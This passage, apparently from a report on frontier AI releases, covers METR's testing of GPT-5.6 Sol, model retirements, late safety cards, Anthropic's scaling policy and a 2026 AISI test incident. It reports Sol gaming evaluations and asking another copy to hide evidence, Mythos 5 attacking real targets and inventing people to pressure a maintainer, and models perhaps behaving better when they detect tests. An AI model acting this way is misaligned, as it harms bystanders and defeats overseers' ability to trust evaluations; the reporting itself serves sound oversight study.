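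METR dealt with the pace partly by forecasting. It extended the trend in time horizons using deliberately pessimistic assumptions and got 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too short for a model to cause a catastrophe. So it judged that for six months OpenAI's models would pose little risk of the kinds it studied, unless progress broke from the trend.

The forecast was useful because METR published no evaluation report on any model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may have to skip some releases because of limited capacity. But a forecast of software skills can't detect a jump in a different skill, such as GPT-5.5's jump in hacking.

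Frequent releases help testing in one way, because conversations with the previous model provide realistic test material. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the last reply in each. Software then labelled any safety problems. This tests a model on what people ask, though OpenAI notes that their requests change over time.

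### GPT-5.6 Sol and the measurement that failed

METR published its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three sizes, on 26 June 2026. METR had more access to this model than to most earlier ones. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own programming software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use.

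METR still couldn't measure a reliable time horizon for Sol, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. METR has few very long tasks, so when a model cheats on several of them, the result depends largely on how METR counts those attempts.

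| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Each method has a flaw. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could have. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks. The choice had hardly mattered seven months earlier, when METR found 14 cheats in 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those as successes would have raised the model's time horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

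METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Outside testing is supposed to reduce reliance on a laboratory's own results, but METR's main finding depended on them.

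The misbehaviour OpenAI reported in Sol included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. Telling real improvement from concealment would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide. The argument is reasonable, but it means a laboratory has no simple way to show that a well-behaved model is safe.

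OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before publication. The two organisations informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusions or its tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for this work. OpenAI's influence therefore came through access and the contract.

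### Retiring old models

When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT for most users without warning. This disrupted the work of people who relied on particular models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth and called its replacement "flat" or "lobotomized". Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, and the company soon restored the model for paying users.

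Some of what users missed about GPT-4o may have been its flattery, so a safety improvement could feel like a loss. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please, and it trained GPT-5 specifically against this. In early tests with real users, excessive agreement was 69% to 75% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4 from the API on 23 October.

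| Model | Released | Left the API | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | due 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 8 months |

(GPT-4 had several versions, and the original one from March 2023 went earlier, on 26 March 2026.)

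When a model is retired, a company that has built software on it must test the replacement on its own tasks and often rewrite its prompts. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called the 2026 list of retirements unprecedented in size and pointed out that it gave a shutdown date for a model that was already gone. According to OpenAI, customers who fine-tuned a model lose their version when the base model is retired, and cannot take the weights elsewhere. From 6 January 2027, they won't be able to start new fine-tuning through the self-serve platform. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

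The loss is harder to repair for research because, as happened with GPT-3, researchers can no longer repeat old tests on GPT-4 or run new ones. When Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it could not find scores for the original GPT-4 on three of its benchmarks, so it used versions from June 2023 and April 2024. OpenAI also shut down both of those versions on 23 October. Since July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to repeat METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through the public API.

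## Gemini and Grok: when the safety report appears

Few outside evaluators get to test a model before its release, as METR did with GPT-5. Everyone else depends on the system card or model card, in which the laboratory reports its own tests. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI each released a model without such a card. Google and xAI published theirs weeks later, while OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need one.

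### From LaMDA to Gemini 4

Google's chatbot Bard first ran on LaMDA, which had 137 billion parameters, and from May 2023 on PaLM 2. According to press reports, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. It was smaller than PaLM but had over four times as much training text, so its ratio of training text to parameters was closer to the one suggested by Chinchilla's results.

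Gemini 1.0 followed in December 2023. Google trained it on text, images, audio and video together, whereas developers had often attached a separately trained image model to a finished language model. Software turns a patch of an image or a short stretch of sound into vectors like those for words and puts them all in one sequence. Attention can then draw on both the picture and the earlier words when the model predicts the next word of a caption.

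Gemini 1.5, a mixture-of-experts model released in February 2024, had a context window of a million tokens, almost 500 times as large as GPT-3's. A million tokens is about 2,500 pages of text. Claude 2.1, released three months earlier, could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Video fills a context window much faster than text does. Gemini 2.5 Pro can process up to three hours of video, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

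By 2026 Google was releasing models only weeks apart. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. (Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models.) Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) says that 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash, so 3.7 Flash probably didn't need a new pretraining run.

Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Gemini 4 Neon, released in mid-November, was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google intends Carbon for the hardest long projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday tasks, and Neon for work in between.

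Argon can write up to a million tokens in a single response, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models, so evaluators need to give it as many tokens to reason with as users get.

### Grok and its undisclosed size

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 for a chatbot that could read posts on Musk's social network X. It later published the weights, which showed that Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, and xAI released its weights a year later.

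The company disclosed less about later models. For Grok 3, released in February 2025, it gave no parameter or token count and claimed only that training had taken ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which models xAI meant. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, again without publishing its size. The company has since become SpaceXAI, part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with the coding company Cursor and released it in July 2026, followed by Grok 4.7 on 21 September.

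### Gemini 2.5 Pro: access in March, a card in April

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. There was no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that one was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out three promises that Google appeared to have broken:

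- **White House, July 2023:** to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including tests for dangerous capabilities.
- **G7 code of conduct, October 2023:** to report publicly what advanced systems can do, their limitations, and what they should and shouldn't be used for.
- **Seoul summit, May 2024:** to be open about safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and to explain what part outsiders play in them.

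Google replied that it had tested the model before release. It didn't answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared about three weeks after the model and was six pages long. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It still called the model a "preview" and promised a more detailed report with the final version.

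Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked, for example, detailed results from attempts to get instructions for biological weapons out of the model. He suggested that either Google hadn't finished its safety tests, or it had a new policy of withholding the results until every Google user could have the model.

The second explanation fits what happened next. Google's full technical report is dated 17 June, the day the final version of the model came out and 12 weeks after the public first got access. If Google had tested the model before release, as it said, it already had at least some results in March.

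As Nolan and Kahn quote them, the promises set no deadline, so it is hard to prove that Google broke any of them by publishing late. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and by mid-April Google was already offering the model widely to American college students. The dispute continued into August, when British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust", as Fortune reported.

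### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers. It said its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, so GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a safety report. Two days later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card.

OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 wasn't its best model, but it had advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities and found it below the company's thresholds, but those results are weak evidence about a stronger successor. Within ten days of GPT-4.1's release, the startup SplxAI and researchers led by Owain Evans had separately found signs that it was less aligned than GPT-4o. A system card might have reported the problem, or shown that OpenAI hadn't looked for it.

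xAI took longer than Google. When Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at rival companies objected in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation reckless. Both worked for competitors, but the missing document was easy for anyone to verify.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. xAI's greatest concern was the model's knowledge of biology, which it found to "significantly exceed human expert baselines". It also found strong abilities in chemistry. In hacking, outside testers judged that Grok 4 could not carry out a whole attack as well as a human professional. xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, because it considered existing controls on those weapons strong.

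The public had been using Grok 4 for six weeks before xAI disclosed its main worry about the model. The card describes the extra safeguards in place "as of this writing", so it doesn't show which of them existed on 9 July.

xAI did better with its next model, Grok 4 Fast. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the launch, 19 September, and describes tests that xAI ran before release on a nearly final version. In September 2026 xAI and five other companies signed a White House accord, but Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* describes a pledge to improve internal controls and monitoring, which would not by itself give the public a report.

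### What "preview" and "frontier" decide

When a company calls a model a preview, it delays the point at which it considers the model released, and a model that never leaves the experimental stage may never get a safety report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for the Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.0 but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and explains in a footnote that Google released Pro only as an experimental model.

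Google can also change a model's label after release. When it released a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it renamed the March version from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* explains that the change was meant to make the two versions easier to tell apart. That is a reasonable motive, but people had already been using the March model, and renaming it didn't change its risks.

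"Frontier" is a relative term, so as a laboratory's best model improves, increasingly capable models can fall outside the definition. A model can also trail in general ability but match the leaders in a field that matters for safety. Hindustan Times reports that Grok 4.7 scored 55% on a set of finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, compared with Argon's 69%. But on a test of repairing security flaws, Grok 4.7 and Argon both scored 68%, tying with GPT-6 Astra for the top score. A laboratory that judged Grok 4.7 by the first result might decide it was not a frontier model and overlook its skill at security work.

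In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy for severe risks, Google promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the "first external deployment" of a "new frontier AI model". A later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the difference could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

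This is a practical rule when new Flash models come out every three weeks. Google also compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger another full assessment. But Google makes both judgements itself, which is the weakness of this approach.

The framework also has an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to "a small number of trusted testers". Google may skip the full assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, even when the model has reached a capability threshold. The exception makes sense for a handful of testers who are helping to find problems, but its scope depends on what counts as a small number.

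### Argon and the Fairwind Program

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 to give defenders early access to models that are good at finding and fixing security flaws. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says the program had more than 650 partners, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software. The first model offered was a security version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which partners could use in CodeMender, a program that finds flaws and writes fixes.

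Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks each partner organisation's background, and only the partner's own security staff may use the models. Staff must log in with strong authentication, and their employer must track what they do. Partners may simulate attacks and analyse malware for defence or research, but they may not share or resell access.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of Fairwind partners on 30 September. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said trusted defenders would get Argon "without cyber guardrails". On 13 October, he announced access for everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

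OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. With Argon, Google instead gave the full model to a limited group of defenders 13 days before the public release, with fewer restrictions than the public would get. With Neon, Google released the public version first and promised partners the security version "in the coming days".

Google published Argon's model card and safety report at the general launch, after Fairwind partners had already received the less restricted model. Something similar may have happened with Carbon, which was still missing from Google's list of model cards on 5 November, eight days after partners got access.

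Google's timing for releases to the general public has improved a lot since 2025. Its list of model cards shows when each card was last updated. For Gemini 3 Pro and the later models in the table that have a card, that date matches the launch date, so the cards must have been public by launch day.

| Model | General access | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | mid-April 2025 | about 3 weeks |
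| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none | never published |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | by launch day | none |
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | July to September 2026 | by launch day | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | by launch day | none, but 13 days after the first partners |
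| Gemini 4 Neon | mid-November 2026 | at launch | none |

The reports have also become longer. Google published a separate document on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, though a commenter on thezvi's blog complained that Google hadn't named its outside testers. Argon's card is 14 pages long, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217. The longer report covers outside testing, attempts to get round the safeguards, the risk of losing control of the model, and whether AI is speeding up Google's own research.

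Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's thresholds for serious help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. It also could not rule out that the model was approaching a lower threshold for the ability to evade human oversight.

Google monitors the written reasoning of its models for signs of misbehaviour. According to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses what the monitors find to harden its systems but avoids training models directly against the monitors, so that the reasoning stays useful for catching problems. METR had recommended much the same after testing o3.

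A long report can still be hard to use. thezvi welcomed the report's length but often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The card summarized the red-team results as having "satisfied required launch thresholds", which means little to a reader who doesn't know the thresholds.

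The report also went out of date quickly, because Neon replaced Argon about five weeks after the general launch. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives some safety results as plain figures, such as that Neon took shortcuts on 2.45% of tasks in a test of cheating at programming. But it describes Neon's safeguards against misuse as comparable to Carbon's, so a reader needs to know how well Carbon's work to judge them.

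## Claude: release tied to capability thresholds

Google's framework leaves a lot to the company's judgement, but Anthropic tried to leave less to its own. In September 2023, six months after releasing its first model, Anthropic published a policy that required tests at set intervals of compute and time and tied safeguards to the results. It also promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready.

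### From Claude 1 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic trained Claude partly on written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. A model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. A model also chooses the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices train a reward model, as human rankings do in RLHF. Anthropic can therefore change what it rewards by editing the principles, without hiring people to rank thousands of new answers. In its summary of Claude 4, Anthropic still lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI, with principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

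| Release | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 14 March 2023 | written principles in training |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | public website; takes in 100,000 tokens |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | can operate a computer |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | can reason before it answers |
| Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | works on programming tasks for hours; stricter safeguards for Opus 4 |
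| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | much better at hacking; selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | one model in two forms, with and without some safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | a newer model in the same two forms |

Claude operates a computer by receiving a screenshot and replying with a place to click or text to type. Software performs that action and sends back a new screenshot. A model that can do this can use almost any program a person can, so evaluators learn less about it from question-and-answer tests alone.

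### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the American biosafety levels, the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy covers only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Examples include thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

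| Level | Models | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | clearly no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 | none |
| ASL-2 | early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic put Claude 2 here | refusal training, a model card, a usage policy, protection against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy itself | protection against criminal groups, automatic detection of misuse, and expert testers who try to get dangerous help and fail |
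| ASL-4 | to be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | to be defined at the same time |

A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain it through further work costing less than 1% of its training cost. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals for less than that, so refusal training could not keep a model below the threshold. Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison so that companies could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. OpenAI later compared gpt-oss with the open models already available.

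Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra compute, so a model trained with twice the compute and a method twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The three-month rule was for models that improve through fine-tuning or better tools without a large new training run, as many point releases do.

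Anthropic also aimed to build in a safety margin by having the tests give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoids a warning at one test, it has at most four times the effective compute by the next. That is still only two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so the next test should give a warning in time. This assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, but GPT-3's sudden success at addition shows that they sometimes don't.

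If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training the model and analyse the risk. Anthropic could continue training if the test proved far too cautious. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

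These rules applied during training, so they addressed METR's later complaint that tests just before a release come too late. But nobody outside Anthropic could enforce them. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, and the policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing ahead.

### Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trial

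Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

By then Anthropic had defined the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company's most direct test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting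 firm Deloitte graded the plans.

In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reports an average score of 25% for the control group, 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4, which is 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3.

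That was sensible with such small groups, since the factor would have been 2.9 if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%. The upper line was less useful, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given a factor of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. All participants made critical errors, and Anthropic warns that a written plan is a weak substitute for the real task, which also takes materials, laboratory skill and persistence.

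Other biology tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | no concern below 50%; ASL-3 above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | the same | 72% | 64% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
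| Designing DNA that is both usable and able to evade screening | success for at least one germ | none | none |

On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had outperformed experts on 18 of them. The older model had also beaten experts on a virology test with images, so that test could no longer rule anything out. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and noted substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process.

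Anthropic released both models on 22 May 2025, Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It hadn't established whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level, and said that establishing this takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. It continued the evaluation after the release and could remove the extra safeguards later. In effect, Anthropic used safeguards to make up for unfinished testing. This is a reasonable way to deal with a short testing window, but it works only if the next level's safeguards exist. Anthropic could do this for Opus 4 because it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready and was confident that the model was below ASL-4.

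Few laboratories had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a human trial only for Anthropic.

### What the stricter safeguards did

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones as they appear. Anthropic first listed which uses were forbidden, which were acceptable but close to forbidden ones, and which were clearly harmless. It then had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

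Making such a weapon takes many steps, so Anthropic focused its classifiers on universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards reliably enough to provide help throughout the process. It didn't aim to block every forbidden fact. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they and other testers found a few that might have worked. Anthropic says it found ways to fix these and aims to deal with new ones within days or weeks. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions.

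ASL-3 also required better protection of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. One unusual control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them would take long enough to give security staff time to notice. At 10 megabytes a second, for instance, a terabyte would take more than a day to copy. Anthropic described these limits as preliminary.

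### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times, and version 2.2 (2025) took effect eight days before Opus 4 came out. That month, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such policies were still voluntary because the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

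The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. The course notes *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* summarise it as dropping the 2023 promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Some very strong protections against theft are now among the recommendations. Anthropic also committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review of those reports.

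MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarises Anthropic's reasons: the thresholds were vaguer than the company had expected, governments were slow to regulate, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements of the higher levels alone.

Opus 4 supports the first reason, since months of preparation and about a dozen tests had not established whether it had crossed the threshold. The same problem was starting to affect a higher threshold, for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but wrote that "confidently ruling this out is becoming difficult". Under the 2023 rules, a company that couldn't rule out a threshold and lacked the next level's safeguards would have had to stop.

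That timing is also the best argument against the change. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped the promise as a pause was becoming expensive. The pressure from competitors wasn't new either, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise and committed to keeping enough money for a pause. SaferAI, the nonprofit that had tested GLM-5.2, lowered its rating of the policy from 2.2 to 1.9, which put it in the "weak" category, according to the same course notes.

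Anthropic's third reason is still partly persuasive, since its rivals would not have to stop if it did. The risk reports may also give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did. But publishing a report does not require Anthropic to stop a training run, while the 2023 policy at least specified in advance when it had to.

Anthropic now changes the policy almost as often as its models. The list of versions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows three revisions in the first 20 months and, after version 3.0, four more by 8 July 2026. The rules may therefore change between the start of a model's training and its release.

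### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a program called Project Glasswing. The organisations were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that was not on general sale.

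Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. When Anthropic tested whether the two models could exploit flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15.2% of the time, according to hugobowne's overview of the system card. Mythos Preview also solved every task in Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges.

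Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. That number doesn't show how many an older model would have found with the same effort. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If so, the model's main advance was in the skill that attackers need most, which supports the decision to limit access.

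Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the program and later charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It had already suggested in its 2023 policy that vetted users could be given access to a dangerous ability that was also useful, and gave cancer research as the example.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls this the first model since GPT-2 that its maker at first withheld from the public entirely. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 immediately and DeepMind never released Gopher. The more useful comparison is of the evidence. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 before anyone had measured much, whereas Anthropic had test results showing what Mythos Preview could do.

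The limited release gave defenders less of a head start than it might have, because in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability had also increased sharply.

### Fable 5, and whether thresholds delayed anything

On 9 June 2026, about two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Its system card describes two forms of the model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. This extends the arrangement for Opus 4, with classifiers for the public and exemptions for vetted users.

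Anthropic's thresholds changed the terms of its model releases, but there is little sign that they changed the dates. Opus 4 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extra safeguards already in place. The clearest delay was the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but hugobowne's overview attributes Mythos Preview's limited release to the model's hacking ability, not to any requirement of Anthropic's policy. The US government forced Fable 5's temporary withdrawal in June, and Anthropic's six-week pause that year affected training, not the release of a finished model.

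The approaching threshold still led Anthropic to build the safeguards for Opus 4 early, which avoided a delay. Outsiders also can't see every delay. If Anthropic held a model back for three weeks to finish a classifier, a catalogue would show only the later release date.

### The July 2026 test incident

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers have to let it attempt dangerous tasks. In July 2026, AISI asked seven models to retrieve a piece of protected data from simulated computer networks. It switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and left internet access on so that they could download tools.

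Some of the models went on to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

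The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the test live. It also admits that mistakes in some of the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. But Mythos 5 behaved this way even in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the models to stay away from real people, because it hadn't thought the instruction necessary.

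At first AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a follow-up that AISI published in October. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Telling the model clearly that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, it often agreed that attacking would be harmful. In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated but never made the opposite mistake, which suggests that it was looking for a reason to go on.

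Anthropic examined the same runs. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the worst run from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stresses that the safeguards used in its general releases were off. The company also said its own monitoring would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

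Both organisations found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been better at recognising a test. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act in real use.

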